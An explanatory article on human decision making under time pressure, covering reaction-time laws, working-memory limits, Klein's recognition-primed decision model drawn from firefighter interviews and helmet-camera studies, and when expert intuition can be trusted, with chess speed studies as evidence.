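# Time-critical decision making and the limits of human cognition under pressure

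## What makes a decision time-critical, and how fast can a person decide?

Time-critical decisions are choices that people must make within seconds or minutes. Firefighters, pilots, anaesthetists, drivers and people who monitor automated machinery make them. Research on these decisions draws on experimental psychology and on human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. The experiments date back to at least the 1860s, when the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders timed how people responded to one signal and to several.

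A decision is time-critical when its value falls sharply, or vanishes, after a certain moment. An order to leave a building, for example, is useless once the roof has come down. Time pressure is the gap between the time a person needs for a decision and the shorter time available. A person with three seconds to decide is under time pressure if they need four but not if they need one, even though they will probably answer sooner in the second case. The time budget runs from the first detectable sign of an event to the last moment at which acting still helps. It depends on the event and the equipment, and the person deciding often does not know how long it is. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988), which collected cases from experienced fire officers, includes one in which a crew left a burning house less than a minute before its floor collapsed,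 though their officer had no idea that the fire was in the basement.

A fire officer may decide fast because the situation requires it or simply because the decision can be made fast, so Klein and colleagues rated speed and pressure separately. Of the 156 decisions they analysed, 78% took less than a minute, and 61% fell into the two highest of four pressure levels, where the officer was about to lose control of the fire or lives were at stake. Since 39% of the decisions came under lower pressure and only 22% took a minute or more, at least 17%, or about 27 decisions, were quick even though the officer may have had minutes to spare. These figures are rough because the officers estimated the times from memory and the researchers mostly inferred the pressure from a reconstructed timeline.

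### Adding up a response

A response to an event has five parts: detecting it, understanding it, choosing what to do, acting, and waiting for the action to take effect. The wait is easy to overlook, but it can delay the next decision. One officer in the fire study aimed water at what he took to be the source of a blaze and watched for the white smoke that shows a fire is going out. He saw none, and after about 30 seconds he began to worry that he did not know where the source was.

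The understanding part should produce what researchers call situation awareness, which means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next.

A driving example shows how the parts add up. Suppose a car travels at 30 miles per hour, which is 13.4 metres per second, and a child runs into the road 30 metres ahead. If the brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, a firm stop on a dry road, the stopping distance is v²/2a = 13.4²/(2 × 7), or 12.8 metres. Waiting for the action to take effect therefore uses up 12.8 of the 30 metres. The brakes have to come on somewhere in the other 17.2 metres, which the car covers in 1.28 seconds. That is the time budget, and the remaining four parts must fit inside it. With illustrative times for an alert driver:

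| Part of the response | Seconds | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting movement at the roadside | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Understanding that a child is crossing the car's path | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Choosing between braking and swerving | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Moving the foot and pressing the pedal | 0.30 | 1.10 |

The driver stops with 0.18 seconds, or about 2.4 metres, to spare. At 40 miles per hour, the stopping distance grows to 22.8 metres and the time available to react shrinks to 0.4 seconds, so the same driver, reacting just as quickly, has no chance of stopping in time.

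With automation, a machine does some of these parts and a person does the others. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves, so it does nothing if the person misses the deadline. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, so it has already acted if the person is late. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses "in the loop" more broadly, for anyone who takes part in a system's operation by giving feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data. The narrower definitions have the advantage of specifying what happens when the person is late. When a machine fails or requests help, the person's takeover time, which runs until their first controlling action, also has to fit within the time budget.

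### Reaction time and the number of options

The fastest deliberate response is a simple reaction, in which a person waits for one known signal and makes one prepared movement, such as pressing a button when a lamp lights. It takes about a fifth of a second. Donders reasoned that if the person must also choose among several responses, the extra time is how long the choice takes.

William Edmund Hick in 1952 and Ray Hyman in 1953 found how that extra time grows. They measured it against the information in the signal, using a unit that the mathematician Claude Shannon had introduced a few years earlier for communication channels. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, and each doubling of the options adds one more. Response time rose in a straight line with the number of bits. For n equally likely options, the Hick-Hyman law is

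RT = a + b log₂(n)

where a is the time for everything except choosing and b is the time per bit. With a = 0.2 seconds and b = 0.15 seconds per bit, two options take 0.35 seconds, four take 0.50 and eight take 0.65. Going from four options to eight costs no more than going from two to four. It can still be too much. A driver who had to pick from eight equally likely manoeuvres would spend 0.45 seconds choosing where the table allows 0.15, and the total of 1.4 seconds would overrun the budget of 1.28.

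When the options are not equally likely, the average information, −Σ p log₂(p), replaces log₂(n). If one of two signals appears nine times in ten, the average information falls from 1 bit to 0.47 and the average response time from 0.35 to 0.27 seconds. The average response time falls because people respond faster to the common signal. They respond more slowly to the rare one, which is a problem in emergencies because emergencies are rare.

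Designers of computer interfaces adopted the method. According to *Interactive Inference* (2025), Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell built a set of rules called the Model Human Processor, which predicts response time by multiplying the information in a task by a measured constant. Long practice lowers this constant, as does an obvious match between signal and response, such as a key directly beneath each lamp.

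### Two choices at once

The Hick-Hyman law covers one choice at a time. In 1931 the psychologist C. W. Telford noticed that people responded worse when signals followed closely on one another, and many experiments have followed up on that observation. Researchers usually present two signals, each with its own response, and vary the interval between the signals. As the interval shrinks, the second response gets slower while the first hardly changes. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period.

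*The working memory costs of a central attentional bottleneck in multitasking* sets out the standard account, in which perception and movement mostly run in parallel but people select responses one at a time. Suppose that perceiving a signal takes 0.1 seconds, and that a person finishes choosing the response to signal A 0.4 seconds after it appears. If signal B appears 0.1 seconds after A, the person has perceived it by 0.2 seconds but must wait another 0.2 seconds to begin choosing a response. If B had appeared 0.3 seconds after A, there would have been no wait.

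The delay can be much longer. Even pressing a button in answer to a signal can delay a second response by half a second or more, according to *Inter-Individual Differences in Executive Functions Predict Multitasking Performance*, which calculates that a car at 30 miles per hour travels about 7 metres further in that half second. If the driver in the example spends half a second finishing some other choice, the total rises from 1.1 to 1.6 seconds, and the car is still doing about 17 miles per hour when it reaches the child.

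Researchers disagree about whether people could avoid the delay. Some theorists think the bottleneck is part of the structure of the mind, while others think people process tasks one at a time as a strategy (*Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts*). The answer matters for training operators, since training might change a strategy. *Electrophysiological examination of response-related interference while dual-tasking* notes that tasks interfere with each other even when both are simple, and that the interference sometimes survives extensive practice. This favours a structural limit, but because the interference survives only sometimes, strategy remains a possible explanation. Nobody has a good explanation of the mechanism. *Pseudo‐mechanistic Explanations in Psychology and Cognitive Neuroscience* argues that hundreds of studies have attributed the delay to response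 selection without addressing why that stage should be easier to overload than others.

### Four items in mind

Understanding a situation usually requires keeping several facts in mind at once, and working memory, which keeps information ready for immediate use, is small. The best-known figure comes from George Miller's 1956 paper on "the magical number seven, plus or minus two". Part of Miller's case rested on experiments in which people had to identify which member of a known set, such as a set of tones, they had just been given. *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception* reports that performance, averaged over many studies, levelled off at around 2.5 bits, which means a person can reliably tell apart five or six values. For memory itself, Nelson Cowan's 2001 review, *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, lowered the estimate to about four items when people cannot rehearse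 or group the material.

A single item may be large, though. Chess masters recall positions in chunks that novices lack, according to a review of human information limits in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026). A master may see two or three familiar formations where a beginner sees a dozen separate pieces. An operator tracking six unrelated vehicles can't group them this way, and will keep losing track of one or two. Each look back at the screen to find them leaves less time to decide.

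### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, which the journal *Neuron* carried in its first volume of 2025, tried to put one number on the pace of human behaviour. Their method is to ask how many different outcomes a person could bring about in a given time, ignoring any variation that makes no difference to the task. Their main example is an expert typist copying a manuscript at 120 words per minute. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the sum is

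2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

How hard the typist strikes the keys does not count, because it does not change the text. Meister explains in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’* that the typist could produce any of about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. Most people type more slowly. Volunteers in a Finnish study of 136 million keystrokes averaged 51 words per minute, as The New York Times (2024) reported, which is about 4 bits per second by the same calculation.

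To check whether slow fingers might explain the result, Zheng and Meister looked for feats that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. A recent record holder did this in 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second, with almost no movement. The champion at memorising binary digits managed 4.9 bits per second, and a champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds reached 17.7.

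Their full list runs from about 5 bits per second, for choice reactions of the kind Hick studied, up to 50 for recognising objects. The Hick-Hyman figure of three bits in 0.65 seconds, or 4.6 bits per second, fits the low end. Some of the spread comes from differences in how people count bits. The list puts listening to English at 13 and speaking at 39, most likely because the two estimates rest on different assumptions about how predictable language is. The figure of 10 bits per second is best read as an order of magnitude.

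Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski published their objection in a 2025 *Nature Neuroscience* comment titled "The brain works at more than 10 bits per second". In Xie and Alanwar's summary, the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which the critics say makes up most of the information a person processes. Sauerbrei had made a similar point to The New York Times, saying that the rate becomes vastly higher if it includes the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Sauerbrei called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

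Zheng and Meister do answer a different objection, that the brain unconsciously absorbs rich detail from everything the eyes take in. Kittens raised among vertical stripes showed changes in the wiring of the visual cortex, but Zheng and Meister calculate that the animals had learned only about 2 bits about the world. This reply concerns learning and does not address the control of movement.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, distinguishes a choice from the movements that carry it out. When a person turns one face of a cube, positioning the fingers, steadying the grip and correcting by touch are not counted, because they all serve the single choice to make that turn. Jiang adds that every existing measurement relies on a natural body and a fixed task, so people could form inner plans faster than these measurements show, though nobody has measured this.

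Under this division, a driver's small steering corrections do not use any of the ten bits per second, but working out which of several alarms matters does. Twenty independent indicators, each in one of four equally likely states, hold 40 bits. Reading them all at that rate would take about four seconds, and the person would still have to decide what to do.

### Where the laboratory limits stop

All these measurements give a lower bound on response time, often a very low one. The people in Hick's experiment knew that a signal was coming and what every possible response was, and they could see plainly which lamp had lit. They did aim to be right nearly every time, though, and people can always answer sooner if they accept more errors. A choice between two lamps and a choice between two casualties both count as one bit, because bits don't measure the stakes.

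Whether to pull a crew out of a burning building is also a one-bit choice, and with the values above the Hick-Hyman law predicts that it takes 0.35 seconds. Almost none of the difficulty is in choosing between the two options. Klein and colleagues remark that a rule telling officers to get out if the roof is about to collapse is not much help, because the expertise is in recognising that it is about to. No formula in bits gives the time for that recognition, and one officer may recognise the danger instantly and another too late. The law also needs n, the number of options, but when the interviewers asked fire officers what else they could have done at a given moment, the officers usually could not name an alternative.

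## How do experts choose in seconds without comparing options?

The fire officers could rarely name an alternative because, by their own account, only one action had come to mind. Klein (1995), in *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, recalls them saying that they never made decisions at all and simply followed procedures. This does not fit the standard theory of rational choice, in which a person lists the possible actions, estimates where each might lead and picks the best. In that theory the value of an action a is

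V(a) = Σ p(o | a) × v(o)

where p(o | a) is the probability that the action leads to outcome o, v(o) is how good that outcome would be, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. An officer with four possible actions, each with three outcomes of its own, needs 12 probabilities and 12 values. At five seconds per estimate that takes two minutes, and most of the officers' decisions took less than one.

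Klein and colleagues found that most officers considered only one option. They had expected officers to narrow the list to two options and compare those, a hypothesis they thought was radical but that proved too conservative. To explain the finding, they developed the recognition-primed decision (RPD) model, in which an expert recognises a situation as typical, thinks of one fitting action, imagines carrying it out to check that it would work, and then acts.

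### What recognition provides

Someone who has attended hundreds of house fires no longer remembers most of them separately. The memories merge into a general picture, or prototype, of how such fires start, spread and go out. *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) lists four things an expert gets from matching a situation to a prototype: achievable goals, cues worth watching, expectations about what will happen next, and a typical action.

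In one case, a commander was called to a basement fire in a four-storey apartment building. He saw no smoke from the front, then went round the side and found flames climbing a laundry chute. He judged it to be a vertical shaft fire that had just started. His goal was therefore to put it out, and the cue that mattered was how far up the shaft it had spread. He expected his crews to get above it in time, so he sent them to the first and second floors with hoses.

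The crews reported that the fire had already passed the second floor. The commander walked back to the front, saw smoke coming from under the eaves, and pictured the fire reaching the fourth floor and pushing smoke along the corridor. His goal was now to get people out. The front stairway, which had not mattered before, became the main escape route, but he thought the fire might spread too fast for everyone to use it. He called for reinforcements and ordered a room-by-room search. Everyone escaped, though the fire gutted the building. He never weighed fighting the fire against evacuating, because he saw no reason to evacuate until he saw the smoke, and then he saw no reason to do anything else.

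If there is time, the expert checks the action by imagining it carried out in this building with this crew. If they foresee no problem, they go ahead. If there is a problem, they adjust the action, and if they can't fix it they consider the next most typical one. The economist Herbert Simon described something similar in 1955 under the name satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. Simon did not explain how people find such an option without first producing a long list, whereas in the RPD model, experience brings a good one to mind first.

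The speed of this process depends on how often the actions that come to mind pass the check. If each has a probability q of passing, a person who checks them one at a time will need 1/q checks on average. An expert with a q of 0.9 needs about 1.1 checks, while a beginner with a q of 0.2 needs five. At ten seconds per check, the expert takes about 11 seconds and the beginner 50. The expert also has an action ready if time runs out, whereas someone comparing options with a formula has no answer until the end.

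### Three variants

In the simplest variant, a plain match, the expert recognizes the kind of situation and does what is usual for it. Klein asked one officer why he had taken his hoses into a burning house when he could have worked from outside. The officer said he obviously had to go in, because spraying from outside would have pushed the fire deeper into the house. He had taken account of the type of fire, the structure of the house and the distance to other buildings, but never felt he had a second option. In a similar case, Klein and colleagues pressed an officer on whether anyone would have attacked the fire from the back. He said that too many people did, then explained when it would be right: if nobody was inside, if the house was not worth saving, or if an attack from within would endanger the buildings next door. He had not needed to think through these conditions at the fire.

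In the second variant, the situation is unclear or stops behaving as the expert expects, and the expert's effort goes into diagnosing it. In the floor-collapse case, the captain had led his crew into a house with smoke but no visible fire. They found flames at the back and sprayed them, but the flames kept returning. The room was very hot and oddly quiet. The captain could not make sense of this, but he ordered everyone out before the floor gave way. The unseen fire in the basement explains why the water did nothing and why the room was so hot and quiet.

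The captain put his decision down to a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues think the cue was a mismatch, because in his experience heat, noise and the effect of water went together, and here they did not. He never reached a diagnosis, but the failed expectation was enough to make him leave. When the laundry-chute commander saw the smoke at the eaves, he went further and worked out a new explanation of the fire that fitted all the evidence.

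Diagnosis of this kind can go badly wrong. When Klein reviewed 25 poor decisions, the most common cause by far was lack of experience, but some people had all the information they needed and explained away each warning sign. The 1993 book describes a worse case from 1973, when an Israeli general had to decide what to do about a Libyan airliner that had strayed off course. The plane had seemed to prepare to land and then turned west. The general tried to imagine an honest pilot doing that, could not, and concluded that the flight was not legitimate. Israeli fighters forced the plane down, and more than 100 people died. Klein and colleagues comment that even in hindsight it is hard to specify a better strategy. This seems too generous, because failing to imagine an innocent explanation is weak evidence that there isn't one. The general could have asked how likely a lost crew was to behave the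 same way.

In the third variant, the situation is clear but the action needs checking. During a forest fire, a member of the command team noticed that a slight shift in the wind would bring the fire across the road crews were using. The others could picture it, so they closed the road and switched to a less convenient one without comparing the two.

A highway rescue from the 1985 interviews shows a longer search. A woman had jumped from an overpass and was hanging, semi-conscious and face down, on the metal supports of a sign while two firefighters held on to her. The commander first thought of the standard rescue harness, but it attaches from the front. He imagined turning her over and saw that this would endanger her and his crew. He judged that attaching it from behind would strain her back. His second idea, a rescue strap, had the same problem. He looked for another way to use the strap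 but found none simple enough to talk his crew through. Finally he thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to a ladder, which buckles from behind. He considered the four ideas one at a time, in less than a minute, without comparing them.

The belt was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, so the woman slipped through it and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. Afterwards the commander realised he should have used a rope. He had not thought of it because firefighters no longer regarded ropes as a main rescue tool. Imagining how an option will play out reveals only the problems a person foresees, and only in the options they think of.

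In *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, Klein and MacGregor (1988) sorted the variants by how many actions were checked, with none in an automatic decision, one in a verified decision, and several in turn in a serial decision. Klein later treated diagnosis separately. This is an improvement, since the captain's difficulty was in understanding the fire, and the action was obvious once he knew that something was wrong.

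### The fireground interviews

Klein and colleagues developed the model from interviews they carried out in 1985 for the US Army Research Institute. They spoke to 26 officers from seven fire departments, who averaged 23 years of service and all had at least 12. Each officer described an incident that had tested them, usually from the past year. The interviews produced 32 accounts, 29 of them about fires.

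Each interview took about two hours. The officer told the whole story without interruption, and then the interviewers went back over it to build a timeline of what the officer had known and done at each moment. The researchers picked out the 156 decision points from these timelines, defining them as moments when the officer could have done something else. They sorted the decision points by how the officer had chosen what to do.

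| How the officer arrived at the action | Pumping-station fire | All other incidents | Total | Took under a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the situation to a prototype | 10 | 117 | 127 | 114 |
| Deliberated between options | 8 | 10 | 18 | 5 |
| Constructed a new option | 4 | 7 | 11 | 3 |
| All decision points | 22 | 134 | 156 | 122 |

Matches made up 81% of the total, and nine in ten of them took less than a minute. Of the other 29 decisions, only eight were that quick. The researchers had expected officers to draw on particular past fires, but a specific memory played a part in only three of the cases they found, which they counted among the 127 matches. In one, an officer noticed a billboard near the roof of a burning building, remembered another that had fallen, and moved the crowd back.

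Even officers who compared options did so briefly and usually decided on a single consideration. One had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned away. He could use what was left of the staircase or bring in a ladder, and he chose the ladder because it was safer. Another, dealing with a gas leak, had to choose between breaking into an empty house and looking for someone with a key. He decided against breaking in because he did not want the public to see firefighters as "ax-wielding morons".

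Klein and colleagues concede that their times cover only the choice of an action. The times exclude the period the officer spent working out what was going on, which in many cases was the most important part of the decision. An officer who walked round a building for three minutes and then knew immediately what to do would still count as having decided in under a minute. The officers may therefore have taken longer than a minute to go from first sign to action, so these times can't be compared directly with a time budget.

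### A fire nobody recognised

In midwinter, a huge oil tank at a pumping station ruptured and the oil caught fire. The flames rose more than 50 feet, and the wind chill was 40 below zero. Crews came from six small towns, and none of them had seen anything like it. The site had no water and very little foam, and the other tanks looked ready to explode. "Our heads were like stone," the commander said. The crews struggled for two days, then stopped on the third to plan. It took them a week to contain the fire, and they succeeded largely because they brought in consultants who had fought fires on this scale.

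Only 10 of the 22 decisions at the pumping station (45%) were matches, compared with 87% at all the other incidents. In the other 12, the firefighters compared options or had to invent one. Klein and colleagues attributed this to inexperience, saying the situation had reduced the fire chiefs to the level of novices. But they also note that the crews nearly always deliberated as a group, which forces people to put options into words. The pressure was also lower, with 19 of the 22 decisions made at the lowest two of four pressure levels. A single fire is not enough evidence to separate these causes. The consultants are better evidence for the role of experience, because they faced the same fire with the same time available and immediately saw what to do.

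### Weaknesses of the method

The interviews relied on memory, and the floor-collapse case shows how much a remembered story can change. The captain told it ten years after the fire, and the published report contains two versions. In the main text, everyone gets out before the floor collapses. In the appendix, the captain stays behind to look for a man he believes is missing, although he had sent the man outside to rest. The floor of the next room collapses while the captain is at the window, and he jumps out. Both versions include the same heat, quiet and useless water, which are the details that matter for the model.

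A deeper worry about the interviews is that people may not know how they decide. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described experiments in which people were largely unaware of what had influenced their responses. Klein and colleagues reply that they asked officers what they were seeing, hearing and thinking at a given moment, rather than just why they had done something. They also probed first for signs of deliberation, so an officer who wanted to please them would have reported comparing options. The officers firmly denied doing so. This is a good answer to the charge that officers told the interviewers what they wanted to hear, but an officer may still have forgotten an idea that he considered for two seconds and dropped.

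Interviews also cannot rule out unconscious comparison. In sequential sampling models, for example, evidence for several options can build up at once without the person noticing. The 1993 book acknowledges this possibility but puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that such comparisons happen. That is reasonable for conscious strategy, but it leaves open what the brain does at the moment of recognition.

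Many of the 156 decision points were moments that had never felt like a choice to anyone present, and including them raises the share of matches. When an officer could not name an alternative, the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have done, and sometimes they suggested an option themselves. They counted a decision as long as they ended up with two possible actions. The researchers had also asked for difficult incidents, where officers were more likely to deliberate, which lowers that share.

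The team read and criticised each other's coding but did not measure how often two coders agreed. They also did not assess whether the decisions were correct, though they noticed some errors of judgement. They acknowledge these limits and describe their data as a source of hypotheses rather than firm evidence for the model.

### Harder decisions, fewer matches

The same group used stricter methods in later studies. They excluded trivial decisions, and in one check two coders agreed 87% to 94% of the time. Klein and colleagues collected the results in the 1993 book.

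| Group | Decision points | Share handled by recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Urban fire commanders, 1985 interviews | 156 | 80% |
| Expert fire commanders, difficult decisions only | 48 | 58% |
| Novice fire commanders, difficult decisions only | 33 | 46% |
| Wildfire commanders | 110 | 51% |
| Trainee tank platoon leaders | 55 | 42% |
| Design engineers | 51 | 60% |

The often-quoted figure of 80% depends heavily on counting easy decisions. Even expert fire commanders compared options in about four in ten difficult decisions. The coding rule inflates that share somewhat, because it counted any sign that a person had contrasted two options as comparison, even if they soon gave up. Still, the later data contradict the claim that experts hardly ever compare options. A fairer summary is that experts rely on recognition for nearly all their routine decisions and somewhat more than half of the hard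 ones.

The comparison of expert and novice commanders is the most direct test of whether recognition comes with experience. The experts made a larger share of their decisions by recognition, by 12 percentage points. But the two groups made only 81 decisions in total, so the standard error of that difference is about 11 points, and chance could easily have produced it. Trainee tank commanders in their first ten days of training had the lowest share, which fits the model, though they were also doing a different job.

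The design engineers were under no time pressure, yet they used recognition for as large a share of their decisions as the expert fire commanders did. Experts evidently use recognition even when they aren't rushed. The kind of decision also matters. Wildfire commanders used recognition for 56% of their decisions about fighting the fire but only 39% of their decisions about the organisation, such as whether to relieve someone of command.

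### Cameras on helmets

Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015), in *An investigation of operational decision making in situ*, relied much less on memory. They filmed 33 real incidents using head-mounted cameras worn by 23 incident commanders from six UK fire services. Within 24 hours, each commander watched the footage and explained what they had been thinking. The researchers classified the commanders' actions as assessing the situation, forming a plan or carrying one out, and examined their order. Official guidance at the time assumed that commanders assess, then plan, then act.

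The commanders mostly skipped planning. An average incident contained about 41 instances of assessment, 17 of action and only five or six of planning. In 27 of the 33 incidents, the first move after an assessment was directly to action. In the first incident filmed for each commander, 78% of the moves out of assessment led directly to action. Two coders who scored the same three excerpts agreed on more than 95% of the sequences.

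A plain match should look like this to an observer, and the evidence is stronger than the interviews because it does not depend on what commanders remember. Some other results fit the RPD model less well. The pattern was the same at low-risk incidents with plenty of time, which again suggests that haste is not the reason. Commanders with more years in their current role were no more likely to go straight from assessment to action, although the model ties recognition to experience. Cohen-Hatton and colleagues point out that nearly everyone did this most of the time, which left little variation for experience to explain. Experience did matter on the rare occasions when commanders made a plan. Longer-serving commanders were more likely to carry it out immediately, while the others more often went back to gathering information.

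The researchers also saw few signs that commanders anticipated how an incident would develop before they acted. In the RPD model, experts form expectations every time they recognise a situation, and they sometimes imagine the action as well. People can do both silently in a second or two, so a camera could easily miss them. Alternatively, many of these actions may have been habits, a possibility Cohen-Hatton and colleagues take seriously. In a habit, a familiar cue triggers a familiar response without the person first making sense of the situation. A habit and a plain match look the same on film. The difference would show when something unusual happened, because a person acting from habit has no expectations to compare with events and would have kept spraying water at the flames above the basement. The study did not assess the quality of the decisions, so it does not show which commanders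 would have noticed something unusual.

### Is the first idea any good?

Decisions are easier to evaluate in chess than in firefighting, because strong players can judge every move in a position, while nobody can rerun a fire to see whether a different order would have worked better. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that world-class players did not examine many more moves than weaker experts, but focused on the promising ones much sooner.

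In the RPD model, fast decisions depend on the first option a skilled person thinks of usually being a good one. Klein, Wolf and colleagues (1995) tested this assumption in *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess*. They showed players positions from the middle of a game and asked them to think aloud. The first moves that came to mind were much better than randomly chosen legal moves.

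The result supports the model, but the test was easy to pass. A typical middle-game position allows 30 or more legal moves, most of them pointless or disastrous, so a player can do far better than chance and still miss the best move. This may not matter to a commander who only needs an action that works. Chess players can also see the whole board, whereas the captain could not see the fire beneath him.

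## When can a fast expert judgement be trusted?

The fire officers had learned over decades which signs go with which kinds of fire. Other experienced professionals also form quick, strong impressions, and some of these are worthless. In the 1950s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. After field tests and an interview, he felt sure he could tell how well each candidate would do in combat. Results from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

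Kahneman co-founded the study of heuristics and biases, which are mental shortcuts and the errors they cause. Klein's field, naturalistic decision making, is the study of skilled people doing their jobs. The two fields seemed to contradict each other, so the two men spent several years trying to identify where they disagreed. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they reported that they agreed on most of what mattered.

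### Different experts, different yardsticks

The sceptical tradition goes back to a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl, who reviewed about 20 studies comparing forecasts by clinicians and other professionals with forecasts from simple formulas. The formulas did better in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had. In a later review of 136 such comparisons, the formulas did better in 63, the clinicians did better in eight, and there was no real difference in the other 65.

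People lose to formulas partly because they are inconsistent. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from 11 test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then described each clinician's judgements with an equation:

J = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₁x₁₁ + e

The x's are the test scores, the w's are the weights that the clinician seemed to give them, and e is the part of the clinician's judgement that the weights don't explain. Goldberg dropped e and used the rest of the equation to judge new cases. The equations were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they were modelled on, which means that much of e must have been noise.

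Researchers in Klein's field use a more lenient standard for expertise. They usually count people as experts if their colleagues do, and compare them with the best practitioners rather than with the best possible use of the information. A clinician can therefore outperform every novice and still be less accurate than a formula, so researchers in the two fields can reach different judgements of the same clinician and both be right.

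### Valid cues and prompt feedback

Kahneman and Klein settled on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning observable signs that are reliably linked to what happens next. The person must also have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those links. Cues can be valid even when the outcome is uncertain. Good poker players lose plenty of hands, but they can learn which bets make money over time.

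The conditions apply to particular judgements rather than to whole professions:

| Judgement | Are there valid cues? | Does practice teach them? |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse senses that a premature baby has an infection | Yes | Yes, blood tests soon confirm or refute it |
| A fire commander senses that a house is about to collapse | Yes | Yes, over many fires |
| A fire commander judges a skyscraper with damaged heat shielding | Probably | No, almost nobody has seen one |
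| A trader predicts the price of one share | Practically none | No, results come quickly but are mostly luck |
| An expert forecasts world politics decades ahead | Practically none | No, results come too late |

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. One early twentieth-century doctor had a reputation for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he did not wash his hands between patients and was infecting them himself.

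Even within one job, people can be skilled at some judgements and poor at others, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Auditors may be good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Success at one task can make people too confident about another.

Other researchers broadly accept this account, and Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions exists but develops only under certain conditions. Finding out whether a given environment meets those conditions is harder. Someone has to show separately that the cues predict the outcome, since it would be circular to infer from fire officers' skill that firefighting has valid cues. Researchers identified the signs the nurses were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature,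 and checked them with nurses at a second hospital.

### Why confidence is a poor guide

People mostly can't tell their good hunches from their bad ones, because both simply come to mind. Kahneman and Klein illustrate this with a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents. The answer is 5 cents, and checking takes only a moment, but about half the students at top American universities got it wrong, as did up to 90% elsewhere.

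Confidence in a judgement depends largely on whether the information behind it is consistent, but consistent information can still be unreliable. Suppose three gauges agree, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If they fail independently, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. If they all read from the same sensor, the chance is 1 in 10. An operator who does not know about the shared sensor will feel equally sure in both cases.

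Experts are better at noticing when something is odd, as the captain did before the floor collapsed. But that is a judgement about the fire, and it does not help an officer who feels no unease. Klein thinks people who get clear feedback and suffer for their mistakes, such as engineers, usually know where their expertise ends. This is plausible, but their intuitions are also the most likely to be sound.

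### What experts lose by hurrying

Chess offers valid cues and prompt feedback, so it is a good way to test how much worse experts perform when they have to hurry. If their skill is mostly recognition, they should play almost as well in seconds as in minutes. In 1988 Roberta Calderwood, Klein and Beth Crandall compared moves from blitz games, at about six seconds per move, with those from tournament games, at more than two minutes per move. The masters' moves were only slightly worse in blitz, and the weaker players' moves declined more. The study had only a handful of players, and they did not face the same positions in both kinds of game.

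*The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* reached a similar conclusion from the results of a top grandmaster who played about six other grandmasters at once. He performed only slightly below his usual rating, though a drop of that size could take the best player in the world to about sixtieth place.

Players who are good at blitz also tend to be good at slow chess. *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* uses this correlation to estimate how much of chess skill comes from fast processes. But the correlation shows only that players keep roughly the same ranking, which would not change if everyone made twice as many mistakes in blitz. *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016) also challenges the assumption that fast games leave no time to calculate.

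A more direct approach is to compare a player's first and final choices in the same position. Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012) did this with a chess program in *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts’ superior tactical decision-making*. Experts and weaker players both chose substantially better moves after thinking longer, on easy and hard problems alike. This is good evidence that an expert's first idea is often not their best. However, every problem had a clear best move, so players who thought longer had a better move to find. The first move a player considers may also differ from the one they would make if they had to move at once.

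Records of timed games cover far more decisions, but they are easy to misread. In *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022) analysed 80,359 moves by professionals in long tournament games. Players were 1.6 percentage points less likely to choose the program's top move for each extra minute they spent deciding, even after the researchers allowed for the difficulty of the position. When time spent on the move was held constant, players with ten more minutes left on the clock were 0.6 percentage points more likely to choose the top move.

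The Neuroscience News headline *Thinking Longer Leads to Worse Decisions* presents a later version of this result as cause and effect. The more likely explanation is that players stop thinking when they see a good move and keep thinking when they don't. Measures of difficulty based on a chess program can't fully capture what a particular player finds hard.

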